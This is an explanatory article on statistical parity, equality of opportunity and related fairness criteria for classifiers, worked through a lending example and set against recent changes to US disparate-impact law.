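# Statistical parity and equality of opportunity as tests of discrimination in classifiers, including classifiers on graphs

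## Classifiers, sensitive attributes and error rates

Statistical parity and equality of opportunity are two tests for discrimination in automated decisions. Both compare how often different groups of people, such as men and women, get the favourable decision. Statistical parity compares everybody in the groups, while equality of opportunity compares only the people who would justify a favourable decision, such as loan applicants who would repay. The tests belong to fairness-aware learning, the branch of machine learning that trains or adjusts models to meet a stated fairness criterion as well as to be accurate. The decisions can be serious, and the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) mentions bail, sentencing and parole, the filtering of job applications, and lending and insurance.

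### From features to a decision

A classifier is a rule that uses what a decision-maker knows about a case to guess something they do not know. For example, a lender knows an applicant's income and credit history and wants to know whether the applicant will repay a loan. The known facts are the features, X. The unknown is the true outcome, Y, which equals 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The classifier's guess, Ŷ ("Y-hat"), is also 1 or 0. In the simplest arrangement, the lender approves everyone for whom Ŷ = 1.

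Programmers usually use a learning algorithm to find such rules instead of writing them by hand. They collect training data, which consists of records of past cases, each with a person's features and a label, the recorded answer for that person. The algorithm then searches a large family of possible rules for one whose predictions fit the labels well.

Most classifiers work in two steps. A model first computes a score, R, usually a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for people who seem more likely to repay. The lender then sets a threshold and approves everyone above it. If the score really is the probability of repayment given the features, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If those costs are equal, it is 1/2. In lending they usually aren't, because a bad loan can lose the whole sum while a good one earns only the interest. In an example with credit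 scores, Barocas and colleagues suppose that a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. An applicant with repayment probability p is then worth approving when p is greater than 6(1 − p), which means p above 6/7, or about 0.86. A lender with different costs would set a different threshold, which would change who gets a loan even if the scores stayed the same.

### The sensitive attribute, and what the labels record

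A sensitive attribute, S, is a characteristic, such as sex or race, used to compare how a classifier treats different groups. The choice of attribute limits what the analysis can find. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give the example of a process that disadvantages Black women and favours white women. A comparison of all women with all men would not distinguish these two effects.

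The same paper illustrates how past decisions get into training data with the example of an employment bureau that wants to automate part of its matching of candidates to jobs. The bureau's records count a match as successful if the company hired the applicant. For senior board positions, companies had systematically favoured white men. A model that fits these labels well will reproduce this preference. It will also look accurate, because the bureau would check its predictions against labels from the same records.

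The problem is easy to see with the employment bureau, because its labels are themselves decisions. It is harder to see when the label seems to record a fact about the person. Barocas and colleagues point out that nobody can observe directly who has committed a crime, so the makers of criminal risk scores use arrests instead, and arrests depend partly on where the police look. Job performance is often measured by a manager's review. Even with repayment, someone has to choose what counts as a bad outcome. One large set of American credit data, from the Federal Reserve, used a reasonable definition, which was being at least 90 days late on one or more accounts, or having a public-record item or a new collection-agency account.

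A model's output can also affect which data are collected next. Barocas and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Lum and Isaac ran a published algorithm for directing police patrols, made by the company PredPol, on police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. In the simulation, patrols then became more concentrated in the same areas.

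### The confusion table

Once a classifier has made its predictions and the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four cells. Someone who would repay is either approved (a true positive) or refused (a false negative). Someone who would not repay is either approved (a false positive) or refused (a true negative). The counts in these cells make up the confusion table. "Positive" here always means favourable, so a positive outcome is repayment and a positive prediction leads to a loan. Research on predicting default commonly uses the opposite convention, in which the "positive" cases are the people who fail to pay.

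Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 500 would repay, and in group B, 200 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

| Cell | Would repay? | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | Yes | Approved | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | Yes | Refused | 100 | 40 |
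| False positives | No | Approved | 50 | 80 |
| True negatives | No | Refused | 450 | 720 |
| All applicants | | | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The model therefore approves 450 people in group A and 240 in group B. Five rates summarise each group's column. Below, P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1) means the probability of approval among people who would repay, computed separately for each group.

| Rate | Definition | Notation | Group A | Group B |
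|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group whose true outcome is positive | P(Y = 1) | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that receives the favourable decision | P(Ŷ = 1) | 450/1,000 = 45% | 240/1,000 = 24% |
| True positive rate | Among people whose true outcome is positive, the share who receive the favourable decision | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
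| False positive rate | Among people whose true outcome is negative, the share who receive the favourable decision | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0) | 50/500 = 10% | 80/800 = 10% |
| Precision | Among people predicted positive, the share whose true outcome is positive | P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1) | 400/450 = 89% | 160/240 = 67% |

The true positive rate is the share of repayers who got a loan, while precision is the share of people who got a loan who repay. They are easy to mix up because both have the same numerator, the number of repayers who got a loan. An applicant probably cares more about the true positive rate, and a lender reviewing its loan book about precision.

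The selection rate follows from three of the other rates:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The selection rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 for group A and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24 for group B. The model's true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, so the whole 21-percentage-point difference comes from the difference in base rates.

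Overall accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is not much help in comparing the groups. It is 85% in group A and 88% in group B, but a model that refused every applicant in group B would still be right 80% of the time there, because most of them would not repay.

A classifier is calibrated within groups if, in every group, a share r of the people with a score of r have a positive outcome. For example, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay, whichever group they belong to. A classifier satisfies predictive parity if its precision is equal across groups. The lender's model fails predictive parity because its precision is 89% for one group and 67% for the other. Its calibration can't be checked from the table, which gives only decisions and no scores.

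The counts for these 2,000 people support different answers to whether the lender discriminates against group B. A person who would repay has the same four-in-five chance of a loan in either group. Yet an applicant picked at random from group B has only about half the chance of one picked from group A. Borrowers in group B are also three times as likely to default (one in three, against one in nine), which someone might take as a sign that the lender is more lenient with group B. The counts don't show why only 200 people in group B would repay, and they include what the 1,310 refused applicants would have done with a loan, which no real lender knows.

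### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not work

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that removing a sensitive attribute from the data is an ineffective way to stop a model from treating groups differently, because data sets contain redundant encodings, which are other features from which a model can work out the missing attribute. They discuss this approach under the name "fairness through unawareness" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the paper that introduced equality of opportunity as a criterion for classifiers.

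Postcode is the standard example, because an address reveals a good deal about race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. Barocas and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation of the neighbourhoods in which Amazon offered free same-day delivery. In many American cities, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where the service was available. Amazon replied that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Outsiders do not know how the system worked or whether it used machine learning, but Amazon's reply and the investigators' finding can both be correct.

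Many features can together reveal a person's group even if none is as informative as a postcode. Barocas and colleagues mention that visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female, too small to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such hints. Suppose that the two groups are equally large, and that each feature follows a bell curve whose average differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess at a person's group from one such feature is right 54% of the time. With 100 independent features of this kind it is right 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right 98% of the time. A learning algorithm can exploit this without being instructed to, because if group membership helps to predict the labels, a rule that reconstructs it from other features will fit them better.

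Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deleting the sensitive attribute. They call the failure of deletion the redlining effect, after the American practice of refusing mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones, that lenders had marked in red on a map. On four data sets, they trained a decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of simple questions, once with the sensitive attribute and once without it. They compared how often the tree predicted the favourable class for each group.

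| Data set | Gap in selection rates with the sensitive attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 points | 9.32 points |
| Census income (US) | 16.48 points | 16.65 points |
| Communities and crimes (US) | 40.14 points | 38.07 points |
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.91 points | 17.92 points |

Deleting the sensitive attribute sometimes reduces the gap, but not reliably. In the American census data, the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute was sex. Deleting it made no real difference, perhaps because the remaining features included the type of family relationship, with "husband" and "wife" among its values. In the Dutch data, where the task was to predict whether someone had a high-level occupation, deleting sex roughly halved the gap.

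The experiment does not establish that the trees had reconstructed the deleted attribute. In the American data, the true labels differed by 19.45 points between men and women, and a feature such as weekly working hours can predict income in its own right while also differing by sex. This double role makes proxies hard to remove. Barocas and colleagues give the example of hiring for a programming job, where the age at which someone started to program correlates with gender but is also relevant to judging their experience. When Kamiran and Calders also deleted the features most closely correlated with the sensitive attribute, both the gap and the accuracy decreased.

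A sensitive attribute can also serve as a proxy for something else. In another of Kamiran and Calders's scenarios, a bank wants to know whether an applicant's family could help with the mortgage if the applicant lost a job. The bank cannot observe this, so it may use ethnicity as a proxy. Deleting ethnicity from the data prevents this, unless the model can infer it from other attributes. But a lender that never records the sensitive attribute cannot draw up the table above for its own applicants to check whether its model treats the groups alike.

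### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

A rule can disadvantage a group without mentioning it. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is a disproportionate effect on a protected group, intended or not. Disparate impact is unlawful only if it is unjustified and avoidable. In an employment case, as Barocas and colleagues explain, the plaintiff first shows a disproportionate difference in selection rates. The employer may then offer a business justification, and the plaintiff can answer with a less discriminatory practice that would have served the employer as well. British law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Under section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, it involves a rule that applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic "at a particular disadvantage".

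The second concept, disparate impact, is now in dispute for American lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On April 22, 2026, it removed the "effects test" from those rules and declared that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws on disparate impact (KPMG, 2026). On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer's report is for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents both groups together with the Legal Defense Fund.

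## Statistical parity

A classifier satisfies statistical parity if its decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute, meaning that each decision is equally probable in every group. The definition does not use the true outcome, Y. Other common names are demographic parity and independence.

For a yes-or-no decision, independence amounts to equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = B)

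The lender with 2,000 applicants fails this test because it approves 45% of group A and 24% of group B. Independence is symmetric, so parity would also give borrowers the same mix of groups as applicants. Each group submitted 1,000 applications, so half of the borrowers would come from each. Instead, 450 of the 690 borrowers, or 65%, come from group A, and someone who knows only that a person received a loan can guess group A and be right more than half the time.

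When there are more than two possible decisions, each one must go to the same share of every group. Suppose a different lender approves 40% of both groups. In group A, 30% get a cheap loan and 10% an expensive one, while in group B it is the other way round. The approval rates match, but the decisions still depend on the group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, measure such departures with the total variation distance:

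D(P, Q) = ½ Σ \|P(a) − Q(a)\|

Here P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of the two groups that receive outcome a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. For the cheap loan, the expensive loan and refusal, the distance is ½ (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.20. A classifier satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if the distance is at most ε. The groups' chances of a good outcome then differ by at most ε, however the outcomes are divided into good and bad. With only two outcomes, the distance is the difference between the selection rates.

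A score satisfies parity if its distribution is the same in every group, so that any threshold selects the same share of each group. Equal averages are not enough. If everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and half 0.9, both averages are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 would select half of group B and nobody in group A.

### Differences and ratios

Real classifiers almost never satisfy parity exactly, so analysts report how far a classifier is from it. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the selection rates, which is 21 percentage points for the first lender. The other common measure is the lower rate divided by the higher, which is 24/45 = 0.53 for the same lender. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the Python library Fairlearn, extends both measures to many groups by comparing the highest selection rate with the lowest.

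The two measures can disagree badly when the rates are small. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, consider a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as likely to reoffend. The gap is one percentage point, which looks negligible, yet Black people run twice the risk of a false label. A simple formula connects the measures:

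1 − ratio = gap / higher rate

A minimum ratio therefore also limits the gap. If the ratio is at least 0.8, the gap cannot exceed 20 percentage points. But a small gap is compatible with almost any ratio, so Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also talked to five teams that had trained models with one of these measures, and all five had used the difference simply because earlier papers had.

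The ratio has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on whether one counts the people selected or the people refused.

| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 24% | 21 points | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 99% and 80% | 19 points | 0.81 | 0.05 |

If two groups have selection rates of 99% and 80%, the ratio of the rates, about 0.81, looks fairly good, although members of the second group are twenty times as likely to be refused. The difference between the groups is 19 percentage points whether one counts selections or refusals. Reporting the selection rates themselves is safest, because readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference from them.

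Kamiran and Calders chose the difference partly because its size is easy to interpret and partly because standard statistical tests for whether two proportions differ use it. Such tests matter in small samples. With 20 applicants in each group, 9 approvals against 5 is a gap of 20 points that could easily be luck, whereas chance alone would practically never produce a gap of 21 points with 1,000 applicants in each group.

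### Origins in data mining

Richard Darlington stated a version of statistical parity for psychological tests in 1971, but the idea entered machine learning through data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. In *Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* (2008), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini looked for discrimination in records of past decisions. They extracted rules of the form "applicants with these characteristics get refused" and measured how much more often applicants were refused when the characteristics included membership of a protected group. Their method compared people who were alike in the rule's other conditions.

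In *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints* (2009), Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy made the idea a requirement for new predictions. Given a data set and a chosen attribute, their learning algorithm had to make predictions that were accurate but independent of that attribute.

The attribute did not have to be a protected characteristic. In one of Kamiran and Calders's scenarios, several researchers survey patients in different hospitals with vague questions such as "Is the patient anxious?". If the researcher in Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, a model will learn to associate Eindhoven with anxiety. Making the predictions independent of region corrects for this, provided that anxiety is equally common in every region. The same assumption is much more contentious when the attribute is sex or race.

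Kamiran and Calders called the difference in selection rates "discrimination". If an employer accepts four of five men and two of five women, the discrimination is 40%. Using this name presumes that the difference is unjustified, but women and men might differ in ways that would justify unequal rates.

Dwork and colleagues approached the subject from theoretical computer science. They were motivated partly by a 2010 newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments. The bank Capital One used these segments to decide which credit card to show each person. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers. Dwork and colleagues defined statistical parity for such cases, but argued that it was an inadequate definition of fairness.

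### The four-fifths rule

American employment regulators had been comparing selection rates for decades by then. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have been in effect since 1978, according to Felhaber Larson's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the lender's approvals had been hiring decisions, the ratio of 0.53 would have been well below the 0.8 threshold. Group B would have needed a selection rate of at least 36% to meet it.

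The rule is looser than statistical parity because it allows a ratio of 0.8 where parity requires 1. It also has a different purpose, which is to help an agency decide which cases deserve a closer look. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few applicants.

Machine-learning papers and tools often use the rule differently, describing a model as "fair" if its ratio exceeds 0.8. Fairlearn's documentation warns against this. The rule has no validity outside American federal employment law, and even there a violation does not prove illegal discrimination. A developer who passes the test may get "an unjustified feeling of legal invulnerability".

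Acting on the ratio can also create legal trouble. New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis for thinking it would have lost such a lawsuit. Software that adjusts hiring decisions until the ratio reaches 0.8 could expose an employer to a similar claim.

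### American law in 2026

JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine of disparate impact, on which the four-fifths rule rests, to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

The federal government has largely turned against it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy"). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said that the guidelines made employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless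 of the employers' likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently these. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* does not report a final decision. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had done the same for lending in April.

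Title VII has not changed. The opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a page by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), rejected applicants can still sue employers under Title VII, and state laws still apply. An employer with a biased screening tool therefore faces less risk from federal agencies but can still face private lawsuits. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question for any such tool is still whether it measures what the job requires.

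The Supreme Court may soon change the role of selection rates as evidence. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. In *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, Balingit (2026) reports that a group of parents accuse the district of designing its race-neutral admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. A court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants, which is essentially a parity test. The justices will decide whether plaintiffs who claim that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates must show that it has a disproportionate effect.

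New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent audit and publish a summary with each sex and race category's selection rate and its ratio to the highest rate. The law relies on public disclosure and sets no minimum ratio. If a tool produces scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This checks parity at only one threshold, so two groups can match at the median and still differ sharply in the top 5%, where the employer may be doing its hiring.

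### The case for parity

Checking statistical parity requires only the decisions and each person's group, not the true outcomes. The lender can therefore check it even though nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, and biased labels cannot distort the result.

Suppose the employment bureau's records cover 100 men and 100 women who were equally qualified for board positions, and companies hired 80 of the men and 40 of the women. A model that reproduces these decisions exactly makes no errors according to its labels, so its error rates are equal for the two groups. Comparing selection rates, 80% for men and 40% for women, exposes the disparity whether the model used sex directly or inferred it from other features. Dwork and colleagues criticize statistical parity but count this immunity to redundant encodings as an advantage.

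The advantage is smaller when a developer tries to build a model that meets the criterion, because the model still has to be trained on labels, and those labels affect who gets chosen within each group. Kamiran and Calders concede that it is debatable whether to insist on accuracy when a biased process produced the labels used to measure it. They kept accuracy as a goal anyway, because the alternative was to guess which people had the wrong labels.

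Parity also fits some goods better than others. If a city uses a model to decide which residents will hear about a free training scheme, nobody has a stronger claim to the information because of their predicted income, so equal rates are a natural aim. But a medicine should go to the people who have the disease, so a group with more of the disease should get more of the medicine.

Fairlearn's documentation describes two situations in which parity makes sense as a measure of fairness. In one, the data misrepresent the world, as when an organisation has routinely turned away qualified women. In the other, the data are accurate but the world they describe is unjust, for example when heavier policing leads to higher crime figures. If neither situation applies, unequal selection rates may not be a sign of unfairness.

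### Who gets selected within each group

Statistical parity requires a decision-maker to select the same proportion of each group, but it does not restrict which members are selected. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires the same proportion of applicants from groups A and B, but chooses carefully in group A and carelessly in group B. The hires from group B will perform worse, giving the group a bad track record. Hardt and colleagues make the same objection to parity.

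The lender could close the statistical parity gap by approving 450 people from group B at random, which would match group A's 450 approvals. About 90 of them would repay and 360 would default. Their default rate would be 80%, against 11% for the borrowers in group A.

Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They were told of a similar practice at some firms, which audited their hiring to make sure that enough minority candidates got interviews but took less care to invite the strongest ones.

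Statistical parity can hold even when an organisation unintentionally selects the wrong people from one group. Dwork and colleagues describe two groups with different customs. In the first, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance. In the second, it is the reverse. An organisation that wants talent but knows only the second group will look for people with a background in economics. Because it ignores group membership, it can select the wrong people from the first group while recruiting both groups at equal rates.

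A decision-maker can also satisfy statistical parity while discriminating within a group. Suppose an advertiser shows an ad to 10% of people with HIV and 10% of everyone else, but everyone with HIV who sees it has AIDS. The advertiser has targeted people with AIDS, even though the selection rates for people with and without HIV are equal.

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, offer a partial reply by seeking the most accurate predictions that parity allows. A lender who follows this approach has to choose the best candidates in both groups, which rules out careless selection. They also let the decision-maker accept some disparity in exchange for accuracy. They do not claim to solve the problem of subgroups.

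This seems a good answer for an honest decision-maker with reasonably good data, but it is much less useful against a dishonest one, because an outsider who checks only the selection rates cannot tell whether the lender was trying to be accurate. Dwork and colleagues looked beyond parity partly because they distrusted the decision-maker.

### When base rates differ

Hardt and colleagues also object that parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A perfect model for the lender would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a statistical parity gap of 30 percentage points.

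Kamiran and Calders proved that closing such a gap lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by at least the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the reduction in the gap. Here that is 0.5 × 30 = 15 percentage points, or 300 wrong decisions among the 2,000 applicants. The lender could approve 300 people in group B who will default, refuse 300 people in group A who would repay, or make 300 errors split between the two. It cannot avoid these errors by choosing more carefully, because only 200 people in group B will repay.

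A defender of parity can answer that no real lender predicts repayment perfectly, and that whether someone would repay depends on their circumstances. If group B earns less because employers discriminate against it, even a lender that predicts repayment perfectly passes on the effects of that discrimination. This is a serious reason to distribute loans differently, but the 300 people would still be unable to repay. The objection to parity is weaker for training places, because someone with less preparation may benefit just as much.

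Another response is to require parity only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Conditional statistical parity means that, for every value d of a chosen factor D, the selection rates are equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = A, D = d) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = B, D = d)

Fairlearn's documentation illustrates the idea with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men had a higher admission rate overall, but women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Of 85 departments, four showed a bias against women and six a bias against men. In a hypothetical university with two departments, one admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex. If 800 of 1,000 men apply to the first department and 800 of 1,000 women to the second, and the rest apply to the other department, the university admits 52% of the men and 28% of the women, a gap of 24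 percentage points, even though each department admits men and women at the same rate.

The result of a conditional parity test then depends on which factors count as legitimate. Conditioning on postcode would excuse redlining, since a bank that refuses a whole neighbourhood treats everyone in it alike. If the analyst conditions on every feature a model uses, any model that does not use the sensitive attribute passes, because it gives people with identical features identical decisions. Conditional parity is then the same as the "fairness through unawareness" that Hardt and colleagues rejected.

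Finer comparisons also leave fewer people in each cell and create more chances for false alarms. If nobody discriminated in any of 85 departments, a test with a 5% error rate would still flag about four of them on average.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed an alternative that compares individuals. Their principle, now usually called individual fairness, is that people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar treatment. To make this precise, they assume that there is a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is 0 if the two are alike for the purposes of the decision and close to 1 if they are very different. They also allow the classifier, M, to randomise, so that each person gets a probability of a loan instead of a definite answer. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

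D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the total variation distance. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1, for example, can have approval probabilities that differ by at most 10 points. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. An ordinary threshold violates it, because two applicants with nearly identical scores can fall on opposite sides. Approval probabilities have to rise gradually instead. Among all the rules that meet the condition, the lender can choose the one that costs it least, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming.

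The condition prevents the careless selection that parity allows, because a lender that approves creditworthy people in group A must also approve equally creditworthy people in group B.

Individual fairness sometimes leads to statistical parity. Dwork and colleagues showed that whether it does depends on the earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth spread over the space of possible applicants, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels. The statistical parity gap of an individually fair classifier is at most this distance, and if no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair classifier has a gap equal to it.

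In the lender example, suppose that all repayers are alike, all non-repayers are alike, and the distance between a repayer and a non-repayer is 1. Turning group B's mix of 20% repayers into group A's 50% means moving 30% of the group a distance of 1, so an individually fair lender can have a gap of up to 30 points, which is the gap the perfect predictor has. If the distance were only 0.2, the gap could be no more than 6 points. Treating similar people similarly guarantees near parity only when the groups are already similar by the chosen measure.

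Dwork and colleagues admit that individual fairness can fail to protect a group when the groups are very different. In one of their examples, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of the minority have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. A lender may show everyone with a low score a worse offer. If it wants to get rid of the minority, it can replace that offer with a hostile message, which drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority while still treating everyone with a low score the same.

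Their remedy, "fair affirmative action", requires statistical parity and relaxes the similarity condition between the groups, while still treating similar people within the same group similarly. The algorithm matches each member of the minority with members of the majority, keeping the total distance between matches as small as possible, and then treats the minority member as it would treat the matches.

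Unlike statistical parity, individual fairness requires agreement about who is similar to whom. Dwork and colleagues call defining the distances between people one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose a measure, which would be public and open to revision, and they point out that lenders and colleges already use implicit measures such as credit scores and test results. But a credit score can contain the same biases as the labels that parity was supposed to avoid.

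### When the two ideas clash

Xu and Strohmer (2024) show when the two kinds of fairness conflict. They look for the adjustment to a model's existing predictions that achieves statistical parity with the smallest average squared change. In their college example, the model predicts students' grades from test scores. If there are as many men as women, the best adjustment pairs the man and woman at the same percentile of their own groups and gives both the average of their two predictions.

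Suppose that women's predicted grades have the same distribution as men's, shifted up by 0.2 points. The adjustment raises every man's grade by 0.1 and lowers every woman's by 0.1, so a man and a woman who both started at 3.2 end up at 3.3 and 3.1. This violates the Lipschitz condition, which required identical results for them because their original predictions were identical and the distance between them was therefore zero. Multiplying all the distances by a constant would not fix this, since their distance would still be zero.

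Xu and Strohmer proved that this happens whenever the original predictions do not already satisfy parity, as long as the adjustment is defined for every possible prediction in every group. Adjusting only partway towards parity does not remove the conflict either. The theorem applies only to the most accurate adjustments. A useless model that predicts the same grade for everyone satisfies both criteria.

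A looser version of individual fairness can coexist with parity. It requires only that people whose original predictions were within ε of each other get results within δ of each other. The college's adjustment meets this requirement if students who started less than 0.1 apart are allowed to end up as much as 0.3 apart. If a gap of 0.3 is too large, the college can make half the adjustment. Women's predictions would then remain 0.1 points higher than men's, and a man and a woman with the same original prediction would end up 0.1 apart.

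The conflict arises only if the original predictions are the right measure of who is similar. Dwork and colleagues mention a view of affirmative action on which they are not. If unequal access to resources has left one group's potential undeveloped, its strongest members may be more like the strongest members of the other group than their measured qualifications suggest. On that view, the man and the woman at the same percentile are the similar pair, so individual fairness requires giving them the same prediction.

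## Equality of opportunity and equalized odds

A classifier satisfies equality of opportunity if people whose true outcome is positive have the same chance of a favourable decision in every group. For a lender, this means that applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan, whichever group they belong to. Hardt and colleagues defined the criterion for machine learning as a condition on true positive rates:

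P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = B, Y = 1)

They reached it by relaxing a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which makes the same demand for people whose true outcome is negative. False positive rates then have to match as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = B, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds, also called separation, requires the decision to be independent of the sensitive attribute given the true outcome. For example, when the criterion holds and you know that an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group does not help you guess whether the lender approved the loan.

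The equal opportunity gap is the absolute difference between two groups' true positive rates. Some papers abbreviate it to "EO", but others use "EO" for equalized odds, so the abbreviation in a results table could refer to either.

The lender with 2,000 applicants fails statistical parity but satisfies both criteria, because its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10% in each group. A perfect predictor also satisfies both, whatever the base rates, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Hardt and colleagues count this as a main advantage over parity, since making a model more accurate brings it closer to meeting the criteria.

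A lender that refuses everyone also satisfies both criteria, so they are of little use unless the lender also wants to be accurate. Equality of opportunity alone does not prevent the careless selection that Dwork and colleagues criticized parity for allowing. The table keeps the lender's decisions for group A fixed and varies its decisions for group B, where 200 people would repay and 800 would not.

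| Policy in group B | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model, as in group A | 24% | 80% | 10% | Equality of opportunity, equalized odds |
| Approve 450 people at random | 45% | 45% | 45% | Statistical parity |
| Approve 800 people at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | Equality of opportunity |
| *Group A, for comparison* | *45%* | *80%* | *10%* | |

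Approving 800 people at random gives repayers in group B the same chance of a loan as repayers in group A, but it also gives loans to 640 people who will default. Equalized odds forbids this, while equality of opportunity allows it and relies on the lender's interest in avoiding bad loans to prevent it.

A score satisfies equalized odds if its distribution is the same in every group among people who would repay, and also the same among people who would not. Any single threshold then produces decisions that satisfy equalized odds. Most scores do not have this property. If half of group A's repayers score above a threshold of 0.7 but only a third of group B's do, a lender can achieve equality of opportunity by lowering the threshold for group B until half of its repayers pass. Equalized odds is harder to achieve and may require making some decisions at random.

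Hardt and colleagues call both criteria "oblivious" because checking them requires only each person's group, decision and true outcome. An auditor doesn't need to see the model or its features. Most of the difficulties with these criteria come from needing the true outcome, which statistical parity does not use.

### The testing literature of 1966 to 1976

Psychologists who studied educational and employment tests had worked out all of these criteria by 1976. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces this research to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether the tests that colleges and employers used were now illegal.

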